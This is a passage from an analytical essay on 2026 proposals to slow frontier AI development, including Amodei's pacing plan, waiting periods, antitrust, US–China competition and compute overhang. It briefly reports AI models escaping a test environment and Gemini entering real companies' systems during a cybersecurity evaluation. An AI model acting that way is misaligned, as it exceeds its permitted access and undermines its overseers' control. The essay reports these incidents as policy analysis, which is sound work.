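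On their own, these incidents support better containment and more careful management, but they support slowing down only when combined with Amodei's point about speed. If each new model arrives before developers have understood what went wrong with the last one, the faults remain while the capability to do damage grows. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion about its own work, at least for a while. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) reports that on November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote about a pause in the company's training that year.

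Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent the time on alignment. He also wants more time for the public to decide how to use the technology.

### Three steps

The September essay set out a plan that starts with what one company can do and ends with what only governments can.

Each frontier company would host **embedded evaluators**, a team of outside assessors (from METR, for example) with access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of its training processes and finished models. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Amodei considers embedding evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. An assessor who sees only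 a finished model can't tell whether its developer waited before using it, or what else the developer is training. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and the evaluators had started work by November.

**Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

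**Global coordination.** The United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. In November Amodei restated this as cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Opponents of a slowdown dispute that combination. He also welcomed a hotline that the White House had arranged with China for reporting AI incidents.

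The steps needn't happen in this order. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the essay within hours, while Huang dissented. Puel observed that no lab had previously committed to unilateral measures of this kind, but called them modest. Embedded evaluators don't slow development by themselves, and the essay gave no figure for how much it should slow.

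### Five principles for a law

The second essay, published on November 30, included some numbers. Amodei presented it as an early outline for federal legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarizes the five principles.

1. *Risk assessment.* A company would have to assess the risks each time it started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
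2. *Testing and auditing.* The government or licensed third parties would test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* The law would require of every frontier company what Anthropic had already accepted.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days.
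5. *Pacing the frontier.* A company whose model crossed a capability threshold could not train or deploy it further without matching gains in safety and security.

Two of these principles, the testing rule and the capability thresholds, could stop a company's work altogether, because a developer that fell short of either would have to pause until it met the standard. The main difference from the halts in the previous section is that development continues under this plan unless a particular company fails, whereas under the draft treaty it stops until everyone agrees to resume. The plan could change almost nothing or amount to a halt, depending on how strict lawmakers make the thresholds. Its effect also depends on what counts as a "matching" gain in safety, which has no accepted unit.

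Amodei also wants federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He thinks companies that comply with it should still face lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, and would let federal law preempt state law only on the specific matters it already covers. Like Amodei, he doubts that the threat of lawsuits is enough to make companies careful.

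OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. As Reece points out, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it should get. The proposals overlap in practice, since a limit on intelligence that rises only when safety methods improve also limits how fast AI advances.

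### What Anthropic did on its own

The November essay also listed measures that Anthropic had taken or was about to take. Amodei called them experiments, so the company could drop them.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment first, according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei, its CEO, said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was prepared to extend the delay.

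Readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose such a trick after such a public statement. Outsiders can't tell a deliberate delay from a planned gap between training runs, but an embedded evaluator with access to the company's plans from before November could.

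Anthropic also moved staff from capabilities teams to work on alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens of technical staff had already moved, and Parekh reports that more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capability leads. This second group is about 2% of the 5,567 employees in Trask's count, but presumably a much larger share of the people who design frontier models. The transfers may be the biggest sacrifice of all the measures, because capabilities work loses skilled researchers for as long as they stay in their new jobs.

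The company also restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. Headlines such as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) emphasized this step, which delays release but does not slow development.

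Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the essay, according to Parekh. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors punish any sign of restraint.

### How much delay a waiting period buys

The waiting period is the measure closest to a true speed limit. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers must wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could get longer over time.

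If researchers wait 14 days before using a new model, they delay its successor by less than 14 days, because they keep working with the older model in the meantime. Suppose the successor would take 180 days to develop with the older model, and the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If researchers use the new model immediately, they finish in 120 days. If they wait 14 days, they have 166 days' worth of work left at the old speed, which takes about 111 days with the new model. They finish after just under 125 days, less than 5 days later than if they hadn't waited.

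In general, if a new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

*w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

Researchers complete *w* days' worth of work during the wait. With the new model, the same work would have taken *w*/*s* days, so the wait delays the next model by *w* − *w*/*s* days. This delay doesn't depend on the length of the whole project, as long as the wait is shorter than the time the next model would take at the old speed. If the wait is longer, researchers finish the next model before they may use the new one, and further waiting adds no delay.

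| Speed-up from the new model (*s*) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 75-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 25 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 37.5 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 9.3 days | 40 days | 50 days | 60 days |
| 5 times | 11.2 days | 48 days | 60 days | 72 days |

The speed-ups in the table are illustrative. Here *s* is the speed-up from a new model relative to the one just before it, across the whole research process, including experiments that have to wait for chips. Neither of Anthropic's published figures measures this. The eightfold rise covers only code, and the fourfold gain that its researchers estimated in March is relative to working without AI. For now, the true value of *s* for a single new model is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

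So the rule slows progress only a little while AI speeds up research modestly, and slows it more as the speed-up grows. It also limits the feedback loop directly, because a model can't contribute to a successor until *w* days after its own training ends, however large *s* becomes. A chain in which each model helps build the next could have at most 26 links in a year with a 14-day wait, and fewer than five with a 75-day wait. Amodei claims only that the 14 days prevent "the tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model starts improving the next one immediately, and give human researchers time to study the model first.

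Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver going 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. After the November essay he changed the 50 to 85. He says the driver needs to stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but by the formula the actual delay would be 28 days if each model made research 1.5 times as fast, or 67 days if each made it five times as fast. With 75-day waits and the fivefold speed-up, the delay would be about a year.

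Häggström is right about the 14 days, which can't provide anything like the year or two that Amodei says would make a difference. The 60 to 90 days proposed for the law could, but only if AI were already speeding up research severalfold with each generation. Either version also needs a clear line between safety research, which could use the new model at once, and capabilities research, which would have to wait. Companies would have a motive to classify capabilities research as safety research, which is the problem Westover and Sheffield raised about any cap on capabilities work.

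### Antitrust law and the White House Accord

Antitrust law normally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement among AI companies to delay their best models could look like such a restriction. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when he signed the July letter. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

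Executives who each say publicly that they favor a slower pace haven't necessarily agreed on anything. But pacing would require them to agree on common limits and perhaps common dates, which would make the plaintiffs' charge harder to dismiss. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would largely avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law don't need to make a deal with each other. This is a practical advantage of Amodei's November plan over the industry agreement he proposed in September.

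On September 3, five state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The labs would negotiate it jointly, outsiders would be able to verify it, and it would last until progress in safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. The legislators turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they didn't regard the framework as a substitute for law. Their statement didn't specify a limit or a measure of progress, and it didn't protect the companies from a federal antitrust suit.

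The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with the heads or senior executives of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, commits frontier developers to four layers of control. As Mascellino describes them, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

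None of these four layers limits the pace of development, which helps explain why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign alongside Amodei. The accord also creates no legal duties, although its text says that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. In November Amodei wrote that the accord had advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. That is a generous reading, because an auditor can check a company's controls on occasional visits without having an employee's access to its daily work.

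### Capture, and why companies don't simply slow down

Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. Amodei had anticipated the charge in his September essay. Critics can point to his promise in the same essay that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. A challenger that reached the frontier later would also have to satisfy rules that Anthropic had helped to design and had already begun to follow.

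Much of the plan, however, does not fit this charge well. The rules would spare small companies and apply to Anthropic itself. An industry seeking protection would usually want a federal law that overrides state laws and shields companies that comply from lawsuits, and Amodei argues against both provisions. His motives may still be mixed, since Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before he published the plan. But lawmakers can judge the testing rules and the waiting period without deciding what his motives were.

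A simpler objection is that a company that wants to go slower can do so on its own. In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that if a lab calls for a slowdown and has the best model, it should stop its own staff from using that model for frontier research. Howard doesn't want a slowdown and would rather give everyone access to such models. He complained that Anthropic asked for restraint while keeping its advantage. In November Anthropic adopted a waiting period that does what he described, but only for two weeks.

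The usual reply is that stopping alone would give the lead to someone less careful. Roger Dearnaley, one of StanislavKrym's commenters, illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think the odds of a good outcome are 80% if they get there first and 60% if a rival does. By their own estimate, quitting the race makes things worse, even though they find a 20% chance of disaster appalling. They can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that slows everyone while declining to stop alone. But every lab can believe this about itself. If the leaders of two rival companies each think they are the more careful ones, at least one company's leaders are wrong, yet both companies keep going.

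The reply also applies to fewer cases than companies sometimes want it to. It explains why a lab wouldn't withdraw for years, but a lab that is a few months ahead can delay for some weeks and still be ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pause in training are examples. A company that slows down for longer than its lead is relying on its competitors to slow down too.

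## The case against slowing down

People oppose a slowdown for different reasons. Some expect China to take the lead if American companies slow down. Some think the danger is exaggerated or invented. Others take the danger seriously but don't want AI companies or a government agency to control the pace.

If all frontier developers agreed to slow down or pause, the objection that a rival would take the lead would largely no longer apply. The other objections in the table below can still apply, and several apply more strongly to a joint agreement than to one company or country slowing down alone. These other objections deserve more weight because most of the proposals described so far call for joint action.

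| Objection | If one company or country slows alone | If all frontier developers slow together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rival would take the lead | Applies fully | Applies only if someone cheats or stays outside |
| Chips pile up during a pause and permit a sudden jump afterwards (compute overhang) | Weak, since rivals still build the models in between | Applies unless the agreement also limits chips |
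| People lose the benefits of better AI | Applies in part, since rivals still supply some of them | Applies fully |
| Whoever controls the brake gains too much power | Weak, since stopping alone gives no power over others | Applies fully |
| Safety research needs stronger models | Applies in part, since rivals' researchers still have them | Applies, and more so the longer the halt |
| The danger isn't real | Applies fully | Applies fully |
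| Nobody could make it work | Weak, since a company can simply stop | Applies fully |

### Trump, Sacks and Huang

On September 13, the day after Amodei's first essay, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He said there could be guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". The next day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the concern about AI a "hoax", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", as long as the country kept its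 edge over China.

David Sacks was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In July, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and plans for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added in the post, which is quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He prefers what he calls permissionless innovation, with the government handling particular risks "in a targeted way".

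In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they wanted to, and wrote that they could simply "agree not to build it" if they didn't want superintelligence. But Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also told them to stop asking the government for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Sacks described the alarm as "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The September debate had started with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who went public with his fears. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for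 major players*.

It's hard to reconcile what Sacks wrote in July with his offer in September. If slower American development would let China win the race, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. Perhaps he didn't expect the companies to accept. A simpler explanation is that he mainly objects to government control, which fits nearly everything he has written on the subject. He was also too quick to dismiss the companies' worry about antitrust law, since customers sued them five days later over their leaders' public statements alone.

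Huang makes a more technical case. At Salesforce's annual conference on September 15, he said that safety comes first, but that it is an engineering problem and doesn't require slowing down. According to *AI 속도 조절 vs 기술로 해결* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, he also argued that no new law is needed because companies can manage the risks by testing thoroughly, they can hold back any product they haven't shown to be safe, and the market already disciplines them. Three days later CBS News published an interview in which he said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." He added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

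Withholding unsafe products from release wouldn't have prevented the two incidents that started the argument, because both began during testing. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, and Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it recognized that the systems were real.

Huang had given a different answer shortly before, saying that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). That is close to what Amodei says Anthropic would do. They still differ on whether each company should decide for itself. Because companies compete, leaving the decision to each of them is a poor safeguard if a worried company expects its rivals to carry on.

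### How far ahead the United States is

Amodei accepts much of the argument about China. He agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because Chinese projects would take risks that American companies avoid and, if they succeeded, could let China dominate democracies militarily. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. If he is right, any longer delay would require China's agreement.

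Researchers usually express America's lead over China in months. They give models from both countries the same tests, combine the results into one score, and calculate how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks for this comparison. Before Kimi K3 was released, it found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months.

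The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on tests of hacking skill, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The gap was somewhat longer on tasks that require many steps.

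| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best US models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, many benchmarks | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |

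Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the two countries near parity, with a performance gap of 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. This does not necessarily contradict these estimates, because a performance gap cannot be converted into time without knowing how quickly performance improves. When two models both get nearly every question right, a small difference in score can also reflect a large difference in ability.

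Estimates in months have problems too, because companies release models at intervals and a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing the Chinese model with the stronger American one makes the gap look too short, while comparing it with the weaker one makes it look too long. The British institute, for example, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In April 2026, DeepSeek's model was therefore eight months behind if compared with GPT-5 and five if compared with Claude Opus 4.5. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's results and compare the lines.

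If the frontier speeds up, open-weight models can be fewer months behind it while the gap in ability stays the same. Their four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the frontier has recently moved faster than its long-run trend.

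America's AI lead over China is probably somewhat longer than public comparisons suggest, because they leave out models that American companies use internally but haven't released. A range of four to eight months fits most of the evidence. In July 2026 Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* after Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of web design code. Kimi K3 was well behind them in later hacking tests, according to The Decoder, although CAISI based its own estimate on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

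The American lead over China is small enough that a slowdown by democracies alone could use up most of it. Suppose the lead is seven months and American companies work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If Chinese companies make a full twelve months' worth, the lead falls to one month. But some Chinese progress depends on American progress. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. If half of Chinese progress came from the United States in this way, that half would slow down too. Chinese companies would then make nine months' worth of progress, and the lead would fall to four months. Nobody knows the real proportion, which determines how much of the lead democracies would lose by slowing down alone.

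### What chip controls add

The United States can also preserve its lead by slowing China down. It restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting chips in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

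The rule is too new to show up in any measure of the gap. The best evidence of its likely effect is in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), where unnamed sources said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely. If that halved the pace of Chinese progress overall, American companies in the example above could also work at half speed and keep their full seven-month lead. That is a generous assumption, because one company's release schedule is a rough guide to a country's progress, and chips also reach China illegally. Huang told a Senate committee on December 3 that he now believes smuggling is happening (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

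Through several years of earlier chip controls, Chinese models stayed only about seven months behind on average, though they might have been closer without the restrictions. Anyone who opposes a slowdown mainly out of fear of China still has a reason to support chip controls, since they protect the lead without requiring American companies to hurry. Amodei wants both controls and a slower pace. Huang, whose company would sell fewer chips under either policy, has disagreed with him about China and open models all year, as Parekh notes.

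### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The argument about a rival would be much weaker if China slowed down too. Coxon hoped that Chinese developers would see the same problems and thought "it should be easy to cooperate" on slowing down.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written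 statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America.

None of this limits compute, training or speed, so it gives an American company no assurance that a Chinese competitor will slow down. But it weakens the claim that Beijing would never discuss limits. Trump's position had also changed since September, when he told reporters that winning would help deal with the risks.

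### What a lead would be worth

Bauschard, a debate coach who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely explain what China would lead in, by how much, or for how long. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had AI working in more factories, hospitals and weapons. A leaderboard position matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as launch cyberattacks that the other can't detect. AI-guided drones also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and energy, which a better model doesn't directly supply.

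Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. He says that China already leads in open models, with three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months, and that Amodei's plan would stop American companies from competing. If he is right, American companies could keep their lead at the frontier and still lose influence over what most of the world uses. But downloads are a weak measure of influence, because one user can download a model many times or stop using it.

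A large lead could also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI that matches people at most tasks, it might attack Taiwan or American interests, or disrupt the American AI effort, before the advantage became permanent.

Bauschard's most persuasive criticism is about consistency. Amodei warns that advanced AI might escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same systems would obey whichever government built them. Trump's position is inconsistent in the opposite way, because he treats AI as powerful enough to decide the contest between the United States and China but dismisses the warnings about it as a hoax. A technology that could give one country dominance over another could presumably also do great damage if its makers lost control of it.

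Winning the race to build frontier AI has little value for a government that believes the AI probably couldn't be controlled. Winning may be worthwhile if the government is nearly certain that it could be, but the government would still have to show what it gained by being a few months ahead.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is the capacity to train larger models that builds up unused during a pause. In February 2023, OpenAI used this idea to argue for developing advanced AI early, while fewer chips were available for a sudden jump in capabilities.

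Suppose that the computing power available for training doubles every year, and that governments ban larger training runs for two years but let companies go on buying chips. If the largest possible run needs one unit of compute when the pause begins, companies will be able to use four units when it ends. They could then go directly from a one-unit model to a four-unit model. In general, if available compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a pause of *T* years permits a jump of

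*g*<sup>*T*</sup>.

Without the pause, companies would have reached four units on the same date, so the jump cancels the delay as soon as the pause ends. It doesn't bring powerful AI sooner than an unrestricted race would, but it means nobody gets to study the two-unit model, from which they might have learned what was about to go wrong.

Better algorithms make the problem worse. If research during the pause kept cutting compute needs threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, the same chips could do nine times as much after two years. Together with the fourfold growth in computing power, the jump would be 36-fold.

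Companies would probably not jump that far at once. They'd have less reason to buy chips if they couldn't train bigger models, though many would still buy them to run the models they already sell. Engineers would also need time to get such a large training run to work. The jump would therefore be smaller and slower, but it would still happen.

Capping chips as well as training removes the hardware part of the overhang if the cap applies in every country that could build a frontier model and lasts as long as the limit on training. The cap must also cover the chips that companies use to run models, since they can switch many of them to training. If the stock of chips then stays at one unit for two years, companies restart with one unit. The Compute Pause Button's production quotas could achieve this. Removing the algorithmic part would also require limits on research, like those in the draft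 treaty.

Another solution is a slow restart, in which governments could raise the limit on training gradually so that companies had to build and study the two-unit model first. This works only if the agreement ends in an orderly way. If it collapses, nothing prevents the jump, which is why Plan A would have each side put its new data centers where the other could disable them.

Pacing creates a smaller overhang than a pause. If compute doubles every year but the permitted size of a training run grows only 1.4 times a year, after two years companies will have four times as much compute as they started with and permission to use about twice as much. Abandoning the limits would then let training runs double in size at once.

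### The benefits that people would lose

Slower development would delay the benefits of better models, and people who died in the meantime would miss them. This argument is strongest in medicine. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that its system found the right diagnosis in 83% of very difficult simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. If stronger models bring further gains of that size, a delay of a few years could lead to many avoidable deaths.

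Amodei answered this at the Salesforce conference by saying that the AI now in use delivers only 5–10% of its potential value, so businesses could keep finding uses for it while development slowed. His argument holds for existing systems. Hospitals could adopt Microsoft's system under nearly all the proposals in the previous two sections, though perhaps not under the Sanders-Casar bill if courts read its list of forbidden traits literally. But the figure supports his point only if he meant the potential of models that already exist. If he included future models, a slowdown would delay part of the remaining value.

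The economic cost of a slowdown is uncertain. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom, and called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". So far the economy has gained more visibly from building AI than from using it, and a slowdown that reduced spending on data centers would hurt that source of growth first.

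An agreement would make this problem worse, because no other country would supply the missing benefits. The loss is real, and whether it's justified depends on how much risk the delay would remove, which a later section calculates.

### Who would hold the brake

Some people who distrust the calls for a slowdown are at least as worried about AI companies as about regulators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition pushes companies toward dangerous choices, but he doubts that a company winning the race should decide how it slows down. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his September essay. Karpf points out in his own summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale of shares.

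Karpf also criticizes the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks obey their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. The November plan partly addresses this criticism, because it would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block training. Karpf's argument is therefore better understood as a case for legislation than as a case for developing AI at full speed.

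Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from a similar suspicion. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he called the November plan's requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and wrote that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. They reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that users can download and modify. A more direct reply is that Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These replies conflict, because exempting small models leaves a gap in the law if they are dangerous, but Sacks is right about the costs if the law covers them.

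He would rely on product liability instead. The European Union has moved in that direction, and from December 9, 2026 its rules treat standalone software as a product whose maker can be liable even if it wasn't careless. Liability works well for ordinary harms, where a court can assess the damage and the company can pay, but much less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it.

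Governments could also abuse the power to block training. An agency could use it to favor a president's allies, or to stop private companies while the military continued. Scher and colleagues reply that a race could concentrate power even more, which is fair if the race would have a single winner. But if several companies stayed close together, as they did in 2026, competition would limit each of them, and a powerful regulator might be the greater threat to liberty.

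### Safety research and stronger models

Amodei sees little sense in the pause proposed in 2023 because researchers can't study a problem that doesn't yet exist. By the same logic, a halt today might leave researchers perfecting methods that fail on later models.

This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Current models already misbehave in ways their developers can't reliably prevent, and OpenAI acknowledged in September that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Safety researchers at those companies therefore have plenty of dangerous models to study without training new ones.

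The objection gets stronger the longer a halt lasts. Researchers would probably still be working through the faults of existing models after a year, but after ten they might have learned most of what they could from those models and need a slightly stronger one to make further progress. A slowdown avoids much of this problem, because researchers keep getting new models but have longer to study each one.

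### Doubts about the danger

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out that in 2019 Amodei called GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, too dangerous to release openly. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, dismissed the September campaign. According to Slashdot's summary, he argued, among other things, that language models aren't general intelligence, so there's nothing meaningful to slow down, and that warnings of danger work as advertising before a company sells shares. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, thinks companies talk about extinction to avoid discussing present harms such as autonomous weapons.

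LeCun's example shows that AI developers have raised false alarms, which is a reason to discount their forecasts, but it provides little evidence about models that have since broken into real companies. Burry may be right about the motive, but companies that oppose a slowdown also have money at stake, and Nvidia earns more when everyone trains larger models. His claim that there's nothing to slow down also undermines two other objections, because if language models are close to their limit, slowing them would give up few future benefits and give China little advantage. Gebru's criticism concerns priorities, but governments can regulate autonomous weapons and frontier training at the same time.

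Huang went further than any of them when he put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. Dina contrasts this with his earlier, more careful statement that apocalyptic predictions aren't grounded in science. A lack of good evidence for a disaster is a reason for uncertainty, and nobody has enough evidence to be certain that it won't happen. His claim is easier to defend because it only covers the years to 2030, while most plans for a slowdown also concern what happens later.

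### Doubts about feasibility

Others, including Amodei, take the danger seriously but think no pause could work. An agreement would have to include governments that distrust each other, detect secret violations, and last while better chips and algorithms made cheating easier. American politics is also an obstacle. Superville and Tang note that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have repeatedly failed in Congress.

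This objection is strongest against a worldwide halt lasting decades and much weaker against measures a government can enforce at home. In the summer of 2026 the US government delayed the release of models from two leading companies, and in November it extended its chip controls to data centers abroad. Both steps required it to find the relevant companies and make them comply, which is most of what a domestic limit on the pace of development would need. Some of the people who call a slowdown infeasible could make it feasible. Trump can't cite China's refusal to slow down as a fixed obstacle unless he has proposed a joint slowdown and Xi has rejected it, and no public account of their two meetings mentions such an offer.

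## The case for deterrence between rival states

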